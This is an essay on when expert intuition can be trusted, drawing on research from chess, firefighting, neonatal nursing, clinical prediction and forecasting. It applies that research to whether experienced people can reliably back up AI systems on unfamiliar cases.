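# When expert intuition can be trusted in unfamiliar situations, and whether it fails where AI fails

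## How experts decide by recognition, and why people are asked to back up AI

Expert intuition is a judgment that comes to mind at once because the situation matches patterns a person has learned from experience. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, first in chess players and later in firefighters, nurses and military officers. The subject now has a practical use because organisations that hand a task to an AI system often have an experienced person supervise it, expecting that person to notice and handle situations the system's training didn't cover. Whether they are right to expect this depends a good deal on what intuition is and where it comes from.

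Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1992 that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account, a situation provides a cue, which is an observable feature that carries information about what is happening or will happen. The cue gives the expert access to something in memory, which contains the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the failures of intuition and Klein its successes. They like it partly because it makes intuition seem less magical. A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing, in principle, the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired, or a small child who tells a dog from a cat by cues the child cannot describe.

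### From chess to the fire ground

Simon's definition grew out of research on chess. In work first published in 1946, Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters generally spotted the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often never considered the best moves at all. The grandmasters then imagined how the game would continue after their favourite move to check whether it was sound, a process de Groot called progressive deepening. In 1973 William Chase and Simon described the ability to spot promising moves as a kind of perception. They estimated that a master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and that a strong player needs about a decade of serious play to learn them.

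Kahneman and Klein count chess among the few activities in which a master will not meet a genuinely new challenge. Fires can present such challenges. In the mid-1980s Klein's research company studied how fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews and equipment at the scene, decide what to do when they have only seconds to act. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, the fire chief in the first interview said it would be short, because "I don't make decisions."

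The chief turned out to be typical. Under a US Army contract, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*. The officers had an average of 23 years' experience, and none had less than 12. Each described a demanding incident without interruption from start to finish. The interviewers then built a timeline and went back over it, asking what the officer had seen, known and wanted at each turn, and what else he could have done. The interviews covered 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, and 156 "decision points", moments when the officer had at least two options. At 61% of these, the officer was about to lose control of the fire or somebody's life was in danger.

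The researchers had expected commanders short of time to compare only two options. They thought this was a radical hypothesis, but in most cases the commanders reported only one option. They recognized the situation as a familiar type and knew from that what to do. The table separates out one fire, at an oil pumping station, which was unlike the rest.

| How the officer settled the decision point | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents | Total |
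|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the situation to something familiar | 10 | 117 | 127 |
| Consciously compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Had to invent an option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

These figures need some care because they record how officers remembered deciding, sometimes years afterwards. The officers so rarely saw any alternative that the interviewers often had to suggest one before they could count a moment as a decision point. The interviewers also did not formally check whether two people would sort the answers the same way. Klein and colleagues say they were interested in the process, not in whether the decisions were correct, and that they regard their interviews as a source of hypotheses more than as firm evidence for a model. According to Kahneman and Klein, later researchers have found the same pattern in system design, military command and the management of offshore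 oil installations. It therefore seems to be a fair description of how experienced people decide under pressure, but the fireground study offers little evidence of how often they decide well.

### One fire, step by step

In Klein and colleagues' recognition-primed decision model, an expert recognises the type of situation, thinks of one workable action and checks it by imagining how it would go. One of their cases shows these steps going wrong.

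On a December evening in 1981, a captain answered a call about a fire in the basement of a four-storey apartment building, a kind of building the captain knew. There was no smoke or flame visible from the street, which suggested a small trash fire. In the basement, the captain found the clothes chute burning and recognised a fire climbing a vertical shaft. Recognising this type of fire brought to mind the standard response, which is to get above it. It also led the captain to expect that a hose on the second floor would stop the flames, which should not have got far because the call had presumably come soon after the fire started and the crew had arrived quickly. The captain never considered evacuating the building instead.

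The expectation proved wrong within minutes. Crews took hoses to the first, second and third floors in turn, but the fire had already reached each one. Then, from the front of the building, the captain saw flames rolling along the ceiling of the fourth-floor landing and pictured how the fire must have run up the chute, hit the top ceiling and spread along the hall towards the front. The captain switched from trying to put the fire out to getting people out. The front staircase, which had not mattered a few minutes earlier, was now the escape route that crews had to protect, and the captain immediately called for more crews. About twenty people got out. In the researchers' view, the first assessment was wrong because it was incomplete. The captain had acted on the closest familiar type of situation before seeing enough of the building, and recovered by recognising a different type.

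A rescue in the same study shows better than this fire how a commander imagines a plan before acting on it, because the captain's first plan at the fire went ahead more or less unexamined. In the rescue, a semi-conscious woman lay draped over the metal supports of a road sign above a highway, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander first thought of the standard harness, imagined turning her over to fasten it from the front, saw that this would endanger everyone and dropped the idea. A second standard strap had the same problem, and the commander could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. The commander then thought of the belt that firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder, which buckles easily from behind. This took less than a minute, and the commander never compared two options with each other.

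The ladder belt was far too big. It is made to go over a firefighter's heavy coat, so the woman slid through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope around her wrists would have worked. Fire crews had stopped thinking of rope as rescue equipment, so it had not come to mind. The method yields a usable action very fast, but it seems to have two limits. It draws only on actions learned through training and habit, and imagining an action in advance catches only the problems the decision-maker thinks of.

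### What the neonatal nurses knew

The best-known case of experts who could not say what they were responding to comes from neonatal intensive care. In a 1993 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter worked with nurses who could detect that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it. The researchers then went through individual cases with them and identified a range of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to create a training programme for newcomers.

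A later study, Militello's *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), shows in more detail how such interviews work. It looked at a different illness, necrotising enterocolitis, in which part of an infant's bowel becomes infected and dies. The disease kills 20 to 40% of the infants who develop it, so early detection is important. Each nurse recalled a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease. The nurse and interviewer drew up a timeline, and the interviewer asked what the nurse had noticed, suspected and done at each point. The interviewer then asked for a case in which the nurse had wrongly suspected the disease, and for one in which the nurse had missed the early signs or attributed them to something else. Militello counted 117 points at which a nurse's view of the situation had changed and tallied the cues the nurses mentioned at each level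 of concern.

Nursing textbooks of the time tended to list the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones. The nurses' knowledge was better organised. They knew that a slightly swollen belly, or a trace of blood in the stool, usually has a harmless cause when it occurs alone. One or two such signs made them watch more closely. If two or more appeared together with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, they usually called a doctor or the nurse in charge. A hard or discoloured abdomen meant the infant needed immediate attention. The nurses were recognising combinations of signs and the order in which they appeared, which may be part of why nobody could state this knowledge on request.

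Militello was surprised to find that the 14 nurses whom managers had nominated as experts used much the same strategies as five nurses with one to three years on the ward. Militello suggests that two years may be enough to learn these strategies, but five people are too few to settle it. A larger gap in the evidence is that neither Militello nor Kahneman and Klein report how often such nurses raise the alarm over a healthy infant. Without that figure, it is hard to know how good the nurses' intuition was beyond the cases people remembered.

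### The sceptics, and a failure to disagree

Other psychologists had been measuring the accuracy of expert judgment for decades, and had found it poor. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at forecasting outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. One reason is that people are inconsistent and often give different answers when shown the same case twice. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg showed how this inconsistency reduces accuracy. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician whose judgments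 it was based on, because it applied the same weights every time, not because it contained any extra knowledge.

Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The book helped him make sense of why he still felt strongly that he knew how each candidate would do, even after statistics from the officer school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. He named this feeling the illusion of validity. In 1969, he and Amos Tversky ran a study in which experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose sample sizes for experiments by intuition and got them wrong, although they certainly knew the rules. The research tradition that followed, known as heuristics and biases, traced many such errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work by answering an easier question in place of the hard one,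 and whose answers feel the same as those that come from skill.

A disaster in 1988 prompted Klein's side of the field to become a movement. The USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most advanced ships, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. The Navy responded with a research programme on decisions under stress, and in 1989 some 30 researchers who studied firefighters, power-plant controllers, military officers and others met to compare their findings. They called their approach naturalistic decision making. They tried to learn from experts by studying them at work, while the other camp stayed mostly in the laboratory and looked for experts' mistakes. The two camps didn't much like each other's work.

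Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree on many points, but after several years of comparing their positions they agreed on most of them, and they subtitled their paper "A Failure to Disagree". They concluded that an intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the person has had a proper chance to learn it. They also agreed that the person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition is met. They thought their remaining differences were largely emotional. Klein still disliked the word "bias", and Kahneman still enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts proved wrong.

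One contrast they describe matters when people are used to back up AI. Naturalistic researchers usually identify experts by reputation. For example, colleagues agree that a fire would not have spread as far if a particular captain had been in charge. Researchers in the heuristics-and-biases tradition ask whether the expert does better than the best available formula. A clinician can have a good reputation and do better than any novice, but still do worse than the formula. Someone choosing a person to back up an AI system also needs to know whether that person tends to be right in the cases where the system is wrong, which neither group of researchers set out to ask.

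### The case for keeping a person in charge

Those cases are hard to avoid, because a trained AI system also works from past examples. It finds patterns that link the features of a case to its outcome and applies them to new cases. When the cases a system is used on come to differ from those it learned from, researchers call the change distribution shift and the unfamiliar cases off-distribution. Suppose a hospital trains a program to flag infections using adult patients' records, then starts using it on newborns. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter found that a few signs of infection in newborns are the reverse of those in adults. The program would still produce scores, but they would be systematically wrong for infants with those signs.

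Organisations ask people to back up AI because no set of training examples covers everything that will happen, and a system's builders cannot list in advance what they have left out. An expert has broader experience of the world than the program does and might see, for example, that infants cannot be treated as small adults. So organisations let the system handle the ordinary cases and rely on the person for the others.

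Kahneman and Klein made a version of this argument well before the current generation of AI. They were thinking of formulas for jobs such as approving loans, where they were happy to see human judgment replaced. One of their conditions for using a formula was a low likelihood that "changing conditions will render the algorithm obsolete". They also agreed that people must continuously monitor the performance of any algorithm that replaces human judgment, and watch for relevant changes in the environment. That is a narrower job than the one people now often get, which is to overrule a system on a single case before the outcome is known. A supervisor who watches a formula's record over months can learn from the results that something has changed, but a person judging a single case has to see it in the case itself.

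Even the narrower job of supervising an algorithm is difficult. Kahneman and Klein cite experiments by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that human operators become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, which is called automation bias. The better the system performs in ordinary conditions, the less practice its supervisor gets at catching its errors.

Vigilance would not be enough if the supervisor had nothing to recognise. Experienced fire chiefs faced that problem one Christmas Eve, when a huge oil tank at a pumping station ruptured and caught fire in a wind chill of 40 below zero, sending up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Companies came from six small towns, but there was no water at the site and very little foam, and nobody there had seen anything like it. Klein and colleagues write that the fire "reduced" the chiefs "to the level of novices". By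 the study's tables, they compared or invented options at 12 of 22 decision points, against 17 of 134 in all the other incidents. "Our heads were like stone," one commander recalled. The fire took a week to contain, and success came largely from consultants who had fought fires of that size before and saw at once what to do.

The comparison is not clean, because the pumping-station fire also had a muddled chain of command and decisions that stretched over hours. The researchers note that some of the deliberation may have occurred because groups were deciding. Still, the consultants' success suggests that the fire could be recognised. It was new to the chiefs but familiar to the consultants, whose experience was different. Similarly, a neonatal nurse might catch the mistakes of a program trained on adults, while a nurse who had only worked with adults might make the same ones. People can also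 realise that they don't recognise a situation and send for help, as the chiefs did. But if the person in charge has learned from much the same cases as the AI system, a case that is new to one may well be new to the other.

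## Checking that the environment and the feedback can teach valid intuition

The consultants recognised the fire at the pumping station, so big oil fires are evidently alike enough for experience of one to help with the next. Anybody deciding whether to rely on an expert can check for this regularity, and for the experience, without watching the expert work. Kahneman and Klein require that the environment contain valid cues and that the person have a proper opportunity to learn them, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Without that opportunity, they argue, a correct intuition can only be luck.

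Asking how confident a person feels can't replace checking the environment and feedback, because people who are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time (Larrick and Feiler, *Expertise in Decision Making*, 2015).

### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

An environment's validity is how stable the relation is between its cues and its outcomes, and so how well anyone could predict those outcomes. It is a property of the task, so it is the same for everyone making the judgment. Kahneman and Klein think it very likely that a burning building gives early signs that it will collapse, and that an infant shows signs of infection before the symptoms become obvious. They think it unlikely that public information can predict how a particular share will do, because the price would already reflect any such information. So, knowing nothing else about either person, they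 would trust an experienced fire commander's intuition about a building more than a trader's intuition about a share.

Experts can't always name their cues, as with the neonatal nurses, so an outsider can't check an environment's validity just by asking them for a list. One sign that an environment has some validity is that a person or formula predicts its outcomes better than chance on new cases. This evidence can take a long time to collect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts took fifteen years to produce an answer.

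A high-validity environment can still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as one because players get better at spotting favourable bets with practice, even though good players lose many hands. They also list warfare, but they offer no evidence for that example.

Valid cues help only people who have had a chance to learn them. Years of service are the usual measure of that chance, but a rough one. The familiar figure of 10,000 hours comes from taking people who became experts and counting how long they had practiced, and Larrick and Feiler note that some chess players have reached grandmaster level in about 3,000. They also point out that improvement levels off when practice stops being challenging. A doctor who spends 10,000 hours on elementary cases does not master difficult ones, and most people with decades of city driving would struggle to drive a racing car.

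Sometimes people have plenty of practice and still don't learn. Kahneman and Klein give baseball scouts as an example of people who failed to learn a skill their environment could have taught them. The scouts watched players all their working lives but gave too much weight to how a player looked and too little to things that mattered more. Slow feedback may partly explain this, because a scout can wait years to find out how a teenager turns out.

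### Two lists of professions

In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau made the best-known attempt to sort professions by whether experience in them produces skill. He started from a disagreement between decision researchers, who described experts as biased and often wrong, and cognitive scientists, who found them better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau argued that the two groups disagreed because they had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had mostly studied experts who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in fields such as physics, where the subject matter is stable. Kahneman and Klein give the resulting lists of professions.

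| What the evidence showed | Professions |
|---|---|
| Real expertise | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance despite experience | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
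| Both, depending on the task | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau looked for features of the work that would separate the lists. Experts tended to do well when outcomes were predictable, when they had a lot of experience and good feedback, and when the thing they were judging did not change while they judged it. They also did better at judging things than at predicting what people would do. Status and length of education don't seem to explain the difference, since grain inspectors are on the good list and judges and psychiatrists are on the bad one.

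Photo interpreters and intelligence analysts are useful to compare because they may work for the same agency on the same country. A photo interpreter decides whether a shape in an aerial photograph is, for example, a missile launcher. The shape doesn't change, launchers of one type look much alike, and a sharper photograph or a report from the ground can later show whether the interpreter was right. An analyst may have to predict whether the country's government will use the launcher, which the government may not have decided yet. If the analyst predicts that it will and nothing happens for two years, it is unclear whether the analyst was wrong, early, or right about a danger that somebody averted.

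But an intelligence analyst's tasks need to be checked separately. Kahneman and Klein observe that analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, while feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. They use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill in some of a profession's tasks but not others, and believe it is the rule in professional life. Auditors can be good with hard figures, such as the money customers owe, and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. An organisation that wants a person to back up an AI system should therefore check the particular judgment it needs from that person, rather than rely on a job title or a good record on similar tasks.

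A weakness of the lists is that the professions did not all face the same test. Researchers have often compared clinical psychologists with a formula, which is harder to beat than a novice. This may explain some of the difference between the lists, but probably not all of it.

### The physician who confirmed his own hunches

Feedback can be quick, clear and plentiful and still teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell a story that the psychologist Robin Hogarth borrowed from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. A hospital physician in the early twentieth century often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. To confirm each one, he felt the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients. The patients he picked out did fall ill, because he was infecting them.

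By the usual tests, this physician was an expert. He had seen a long series of cases, he learned the result of each one fairly soon, and his predictions kept coming true. But he could not see that his own examinations were giving patients typhoid, and examining more of them would only have made him more confident. He could have found out by leaving some of the suspected patients untouched, or by having a colleague with clean hands examine them. A program trained on the ward's records would not have helped, because in those records the physician's suspicion predicted typhoid very well.

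Hogarth called learning environments like this wicked, and those whose feedback teaches the right lessons kind. He later refined the distinction with Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer. They separate the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they use it, as Brooker explains in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*. The two settings match closely in a kind environment and do not match in a wicked one, perhaps because the person has learned from only some of the relevant cases, or from largely irrelevant ones.

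*Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) quotes Hogarth's example of someone in a kind environment, a meteorologist. Meteorologists see the actual weather after every forecast, and their forecasts don't affect it. A college admissions officer gets worse feedback, because the officer finds out how the admitted students did but never how the rejected ones would have done. If the officer has been turning away a type of applicant who would have flourished, the feedback won't show it. A person who reviews only the cases that an AI system flags has a similar problem, since they don't see the cases the system wrongly let through.

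Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applies the idea to the Chernobyl disaster. Anatoly Dyatlov, who was in charge of the test during which the reactor exploded, later asked how the operators could have compensated for design errors they did not know about. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the design, but Brooker seems right that the operators' experience could not have shown them a danger it did not include, however carefully they applied it. It is fair to blame a person for a mistake made in a kind environment, but the organisation that set up the job is responsible for at least some of the mistakes made in a wicked one.

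### The lens model equation

Psychologists have a way of putting numbers on much of this. It comes from Egon Brunswik's lens model, which treats both a person's judgment and the true outcome as things that depend on the same set of cues. Suppose a nurse sees a hundred infants and rates how ill each will become, using temperature, skin colour and activity. Later, somebody records how ill each infant did become. A researcher can then fit two formulas, each a weighted sum of the three cues. One comes as close as possible to the actual outcomes and the other comes as close as possible to the nurse's ratings. The equation connecting them, which Ledyard Tucker published in 1964, is

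r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

All five terms are correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers move together. A correlation of 1 means they move together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relation.

- **r** is achievement, the correlation between the person's judgments and the outcomes.
- **Re** is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them. It is a measure of validity for the cues that the researcher has included.
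- **Rs** is the person's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the formula fitted to them. It falls when someone treats similar cases differently.
- **G** is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is high when the person gives the cues about the weights they deserve.
- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the person picks up something real that the formulas miss, such as an unrecorded cue or a combination of cues that means more than its parts.

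The equation follows from splitting the outcomes and the judgments, each scaled to a variance of 1, into two parts. One is the part that the formula explains, with standard deviation Re for outcomes and Rs for judgments. The other is the remainder, with standard deviation √(1−Re²) for outcomes and √(1−Rs²) for judgments. The way researchers fit the formulas guarantees that the remainders are uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues. Agreement between judgment and outcome can therefore come only from agreement between the explained parts, which gives G·Re·Rs, and agreement between the remainders, which gives the term with C.

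Two invented cases show how the terms work together. In both, C is 0 and the environment is stable, meaning that the relations between cues and outcomes don't change. If they did, Re and G would also change.

| | Strong, regular cues | Weak cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, Re | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Consistency, Rs | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Matching, G | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Achievement, r | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| Achievement if Rs were 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
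| Achievement if Rs and G were both 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Perfect consistency alone would add 0.09 where the cues are strong and 0.13 where they are weak. The second gain is proportionally much larger, raising achievement by two thirds. The gain from consistency explains Goldberg's finding that a formula copying a clinician was more accurate than the clinician. The bottom row gives the highest achievement possible when C is 0. With weak cues, even a flawless judge reaches only 0.40, so an organisation cannot exceed that by hiring a better judge.

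### What fifty years of lens studies found

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these statistics from 78 works covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 individual judgments. (The 2008 journal version counts 249 environments.) Average achievement was 0.55, with predictability at 0.79, consistency at 0.80, matching at 0.81 and C at 0.05. If each person had applied their own rule with perfect consistency, average achievement would have been about 0.64. People in these studies therefore judged moderately well but lost a fair amount of accuracy through inconsistency.

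Predictability explained less of the difference in achievement between environments than the two conditions might suggest. Its correlation with achievement was 0.40, compared with 0.77 for matching. People were about as consistent in noisy laboratory tasks as in orderly ones, but in field studies, which were closer to real work, consistency rose with predictability. Even when strong cues make it possible, good judgment apparently still depends a lot on whether the person weights the cues correctly.

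Participants whom Karelaia and Hogarth classed as experts were no more accurate than novices, even after allowing for experts' tendency to face less predictable tasks. They were more consistent, but not by enough to affect overall accuracy. These findings may not apply to experts such as fire captains, because most of the tasks took place in laboratories and many involved two or three cues, presented as numbers. They would have given an experienced person little to recognise.

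Experts did do better than novices on one measure, with an average C of 0.17 against 0.03, which suggests they were using information that the researchers' formulas left out. In the weak-cue case above, a C of 0.17 would raise the person's achievement from 0.19 to 0.32, the same level that perfect consistency would achieve. Forcing such a person to follow a fixed rule would therefore gain nothing, because it would remove the useful departures from the rule along with the careless ones. C is arguably the most interesting term in the equation for someone choosing a person to back up a formula, because it represents what the person knows beyond what the formula includes.

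How the person gets the information also seems to matter. In environments with more than three cues, average achievement was 0.62 when people had to find and assess the cues themselves and 0.46 when the experimenter gave them the values. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment on skin diseases that also supports this. Trainee doctors diagnosed more accurately if they read a list of the visible features before they saw the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list, even though it was correct, presumably because it disrupted their practised way of looking. Experts may therefore lose some of their skill when an AI system shows them a summary instead of the case itself.

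The results on feedback are in some tension with Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people improved with practice, with achievement rising by 0.18 over an average of about a hundred trials. They found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each judgment helped, but information about the task itself, such as how much weight each cue deserved, did help.

When cues are weak, sensible judgments often precede bad outcomes and foolish ones good outcomes, so a single result gives little information about which rule to use. Even a hundred results may not be enough. When cues are strong, people can learn a great deal from one result, as when a fire captain sends a hose to the second floor and finds flames there. Professionals also see thousands of cases, and learning effects were larger in the field studies than in the laboratory. Quick feedback is probably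 still necessary for valid intuition, but it helps most where validity is already high. Where validity is low, people need somebody to analyse many cases and tell them how well the cues predict outcomes.

### When a formula does better, and what it needs

Someone who is going to analyse many cases anyway could let the resulting formula make the judgment. Meehl's 1954 review started a long series of comparisons between formulas and human judgment. The largest that Kahneman and Klein discuss is a meta-analysis published in 2000 by William Grove and colleagues, which pooled the results of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and clinicians in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. The formulas had a large advantage in predicting, among other things, college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts.

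Meehl felt vindicated by the later studies. In a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that they had overwhelmingly come out like the early ones. That is fair if studies where the formula and the clinician did equally well count in the formula's favor. For many purposes they should, because a formula is cheaper than a clinician. But equal accuracy doesn't show whether the two fail on the same patients.

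Counting how often rules or doctors win can also hide a difference in how cautious they are. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared rules for diagnosing disease with doctors' own judgment and concluded that the differences were probably due to different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A doctor with a low threshold misses few sick patients but calls many healthy ones ill. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each error does, which varies by disease.

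Kahneman and Klein reject the conclusion that clinicians are simply bad at their jobs. Most of the tasks in Grove's collection were noisy or very complex, and the formulas were often wrong too. None of the studies showed clinicians overlooking a strong, simple cue that a formula had used. People are good at finding such cues when they have enough experience and quick feedback, but bad at finding weak cues and applying them consistently. Formulas do both, so they have the advantage when validity is low, as long as some valid cues exist.

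Formulas also do better than people when validity is very high. The route of an automatic train between airport terminals is so regular that either a driver or a program could run it almost perfectly, but a driver's attention occasionally lapses. Experienced people therefore have their best chance of beating a simple formula somewhere in the middle, where the cues are good but too numerous or too hard to record for the formula to use. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* similarly proposes that experts' lead over novices should be greatest on moderately structured problems and smallest at both extremes. In its experiment, which used a moderately structured problem, experts chose fewer but more informative pieces of information than novices did and judged more accurately.

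A formula has its own conditions. Besides a low risk that changing circumstances will make it obsolete, Kahneman and Klein list four others:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- an outcome that people can measure reliably
- a body of similar cases
- a benefit large enough to justify the cost of building it

They had simple statistical formulas in mind. A modern AI system can find useful variables in images or text, so nobody has to list them. But the data still has to contain the relevant information, and if the system learns to predict outcomes, the records of those outcomes have to be accurate.

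The conditions for a reliable formula overlap heavily with those for human intuition, because both are learned from similar cases with trustworthy outcomes. If there are no such cases, because the outcome can't be measured or the situation has never come up, the formula fails, but the person's intuition has no basis either. A lack of data is therefore not enough reason to put a person in charge. The person must also have relevant experience from somewhere else.

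### Forecasting politics, from Tetlock to 2026

Political forecasting is the standard example of a low-validity environment. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* (Wilson and Kiely, 2023) reports that Tetlock collected nearly 30,000 predictions from 284 experts over 20 years. He compared their accuracy to a dart-throwing chimpanzee's. On long-term questions, the experts did no better than untrained people who read the newspapers. They also overrated their accuracy and were good at explaining afterwards why a failed forecast had nearly been right.

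Kahneman and Klein concluded that if educated, experienced people all fail to beat novices, the most likely reason is that the environment offers nothing to learn. They ask the reader to imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, and nobody could have predicted how.

Later results have narrowed this conclusion. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, launched a public forecasting tournament in which five university-based teams answered hundreds of precise questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before a given date. The team of amateurs that Tetlock and Barbara Mellers assembled did so well that after two years it was the only one left. Wilson and Kiely report that it beat the other academic teams by 40% and regularly outperformed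 intelligence analysts with access to secret information. Its members also improved over time, which luck would not explain.

So at least some political questions have enough validity to support skill. The questions in the tournament had deadlines, unambiguous answers and published scores, and the forecasters found out fairly soon how they had done. Tetlock's earlier experts had been asked about a more distant future. It seems best to treat validity as varying with the question and how far ahead it looks, and to doubt any claim that politics as a whole has it or lacks it. The tournament also suggests that professional analysts' poor showing was partly due to how their work was organised, since the amateurs faced the same world with less information about it.

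AI systems have now caught up with such forecasters on this type of question. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 11.3 points a question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Their lead shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the professionals still finished above every bot.

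The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from a separate test in July 2026. The institute could no longer distinguish the performance of the best AI systems from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

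We can't tell from these results how close the professionals or the bots are to the limit that the environment sets. Both may be near it, or the bots may keep improving, which would mean there was more to learn. The results also don't cover every type of forecast. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions and asks how quickly this success fades on other types, such as what would happen to the stock market if a particular party won an election. For traditional questions, though, an organisation can no longer justify a human supervisor on the grounds that the human forecasts better on average.

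### Counting how often a person has met the case

Even in a kind and highly valid environment, people learn only from the cases they encounter. They are often expected to back up an AI system on rare cases, so it helps to estimate how many of those an experienced person is likely to have seen.

A specialist who sees 2,000 cases a year for ten years sees 20,000 in total. If a dangerous condition occurs once in 10,000 cases, the specialist will meet it twice on average, but the actual number can vary widely. If the condition occurs independently and at a steady rate, the chance of meeting it exactly k times is e⁻²·2ᵏ/k!, the Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.

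| Times the specialist has met the condition in ten years | Share of specialists |
|---|---|
| Never | 14% |
| Once | 27% |
| Twice | 27% |
| Three or four times | 27% |
| Five times or more | 5% |

Among specialists with ten years' experience, about one in seven has never seen the condition, and two in five have seen it at most once. An employer could not tell them apart by their years of experience. To be 95% sure that a specialist had seen it at least five times, an employer would need someone with roughly 46 years in the job.

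The real numbers could be worse, because a case teaches a specialist little if they never learn the true diagnosis. If specialists learn it in only half of these cases, the average number of useful examples drops to one, 37% of specialists have none, and fewer than one in 200 has five. When cases cluster, as in an outbreak at one hospital, the share of specialists with no examples is also higher than the table shows.

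However, nobody has established that five examples is the right number. A striking pattern may need only one or two, and a child doesn't need to see thousands of dogs to learn what a dog is. People also learn from cases they haven't handled themselves. Kahneman and Klein suppose that fire commanders, through years of thinking and talking about fires, have imagined many more than they have fought. Twenty specialists in one department would have met the condition about 40 times between them, and if they discuss their cases, a newcomer may recognise it the first time they see it. An employer could learn more by asking how a department shares its unusual cases than by counting years of service.

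By the same calculation, an AI system trained on ten million records of the same kind would have about a thousand examples of the condition, more than any person could see in a lifetime. The AI system has therefore had far more chances to learn a condition that is rare but well recorded, contrary to the common view that machines know the common cases and humans know the rare ones. A person who does better on such a condition must be drawing on something other than the number of cases seen.

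## Checking whether the case lies within the expert's experience

A specialist who has learned from thousands of cases in a regular environment can still meet one that this learning doesn't cover. Kahneman and Klein expect this to happen occasionally in most professions. Their examples suggest that specialists are often skilled at only some parts of their job, and that neither they nor an observer can easily tell where the skill ends.

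### Skill that covers part of a job

Weather forecasting and auditing, two of their examples of fractionated expertise, show how such an edge can arise. A forecaster predicts the temperature every day and can check the prediction against a thermometer within hours. Hail is much rarer, so the forecaster has fewer cases to learn from. It also often falls on a narrow strip of land and can miss every weather station, so the forecaster may never find out whether it fell in some of those cases.

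Auditors have a similar problem with fraud. People who commit fraud try to make the accounts look normal, and an auditor they fool will probably not find out. Twenty years of apparently clean audits may therefore include several frauds, each of which has strengthened the auditor's belief that accounts like those are fine.

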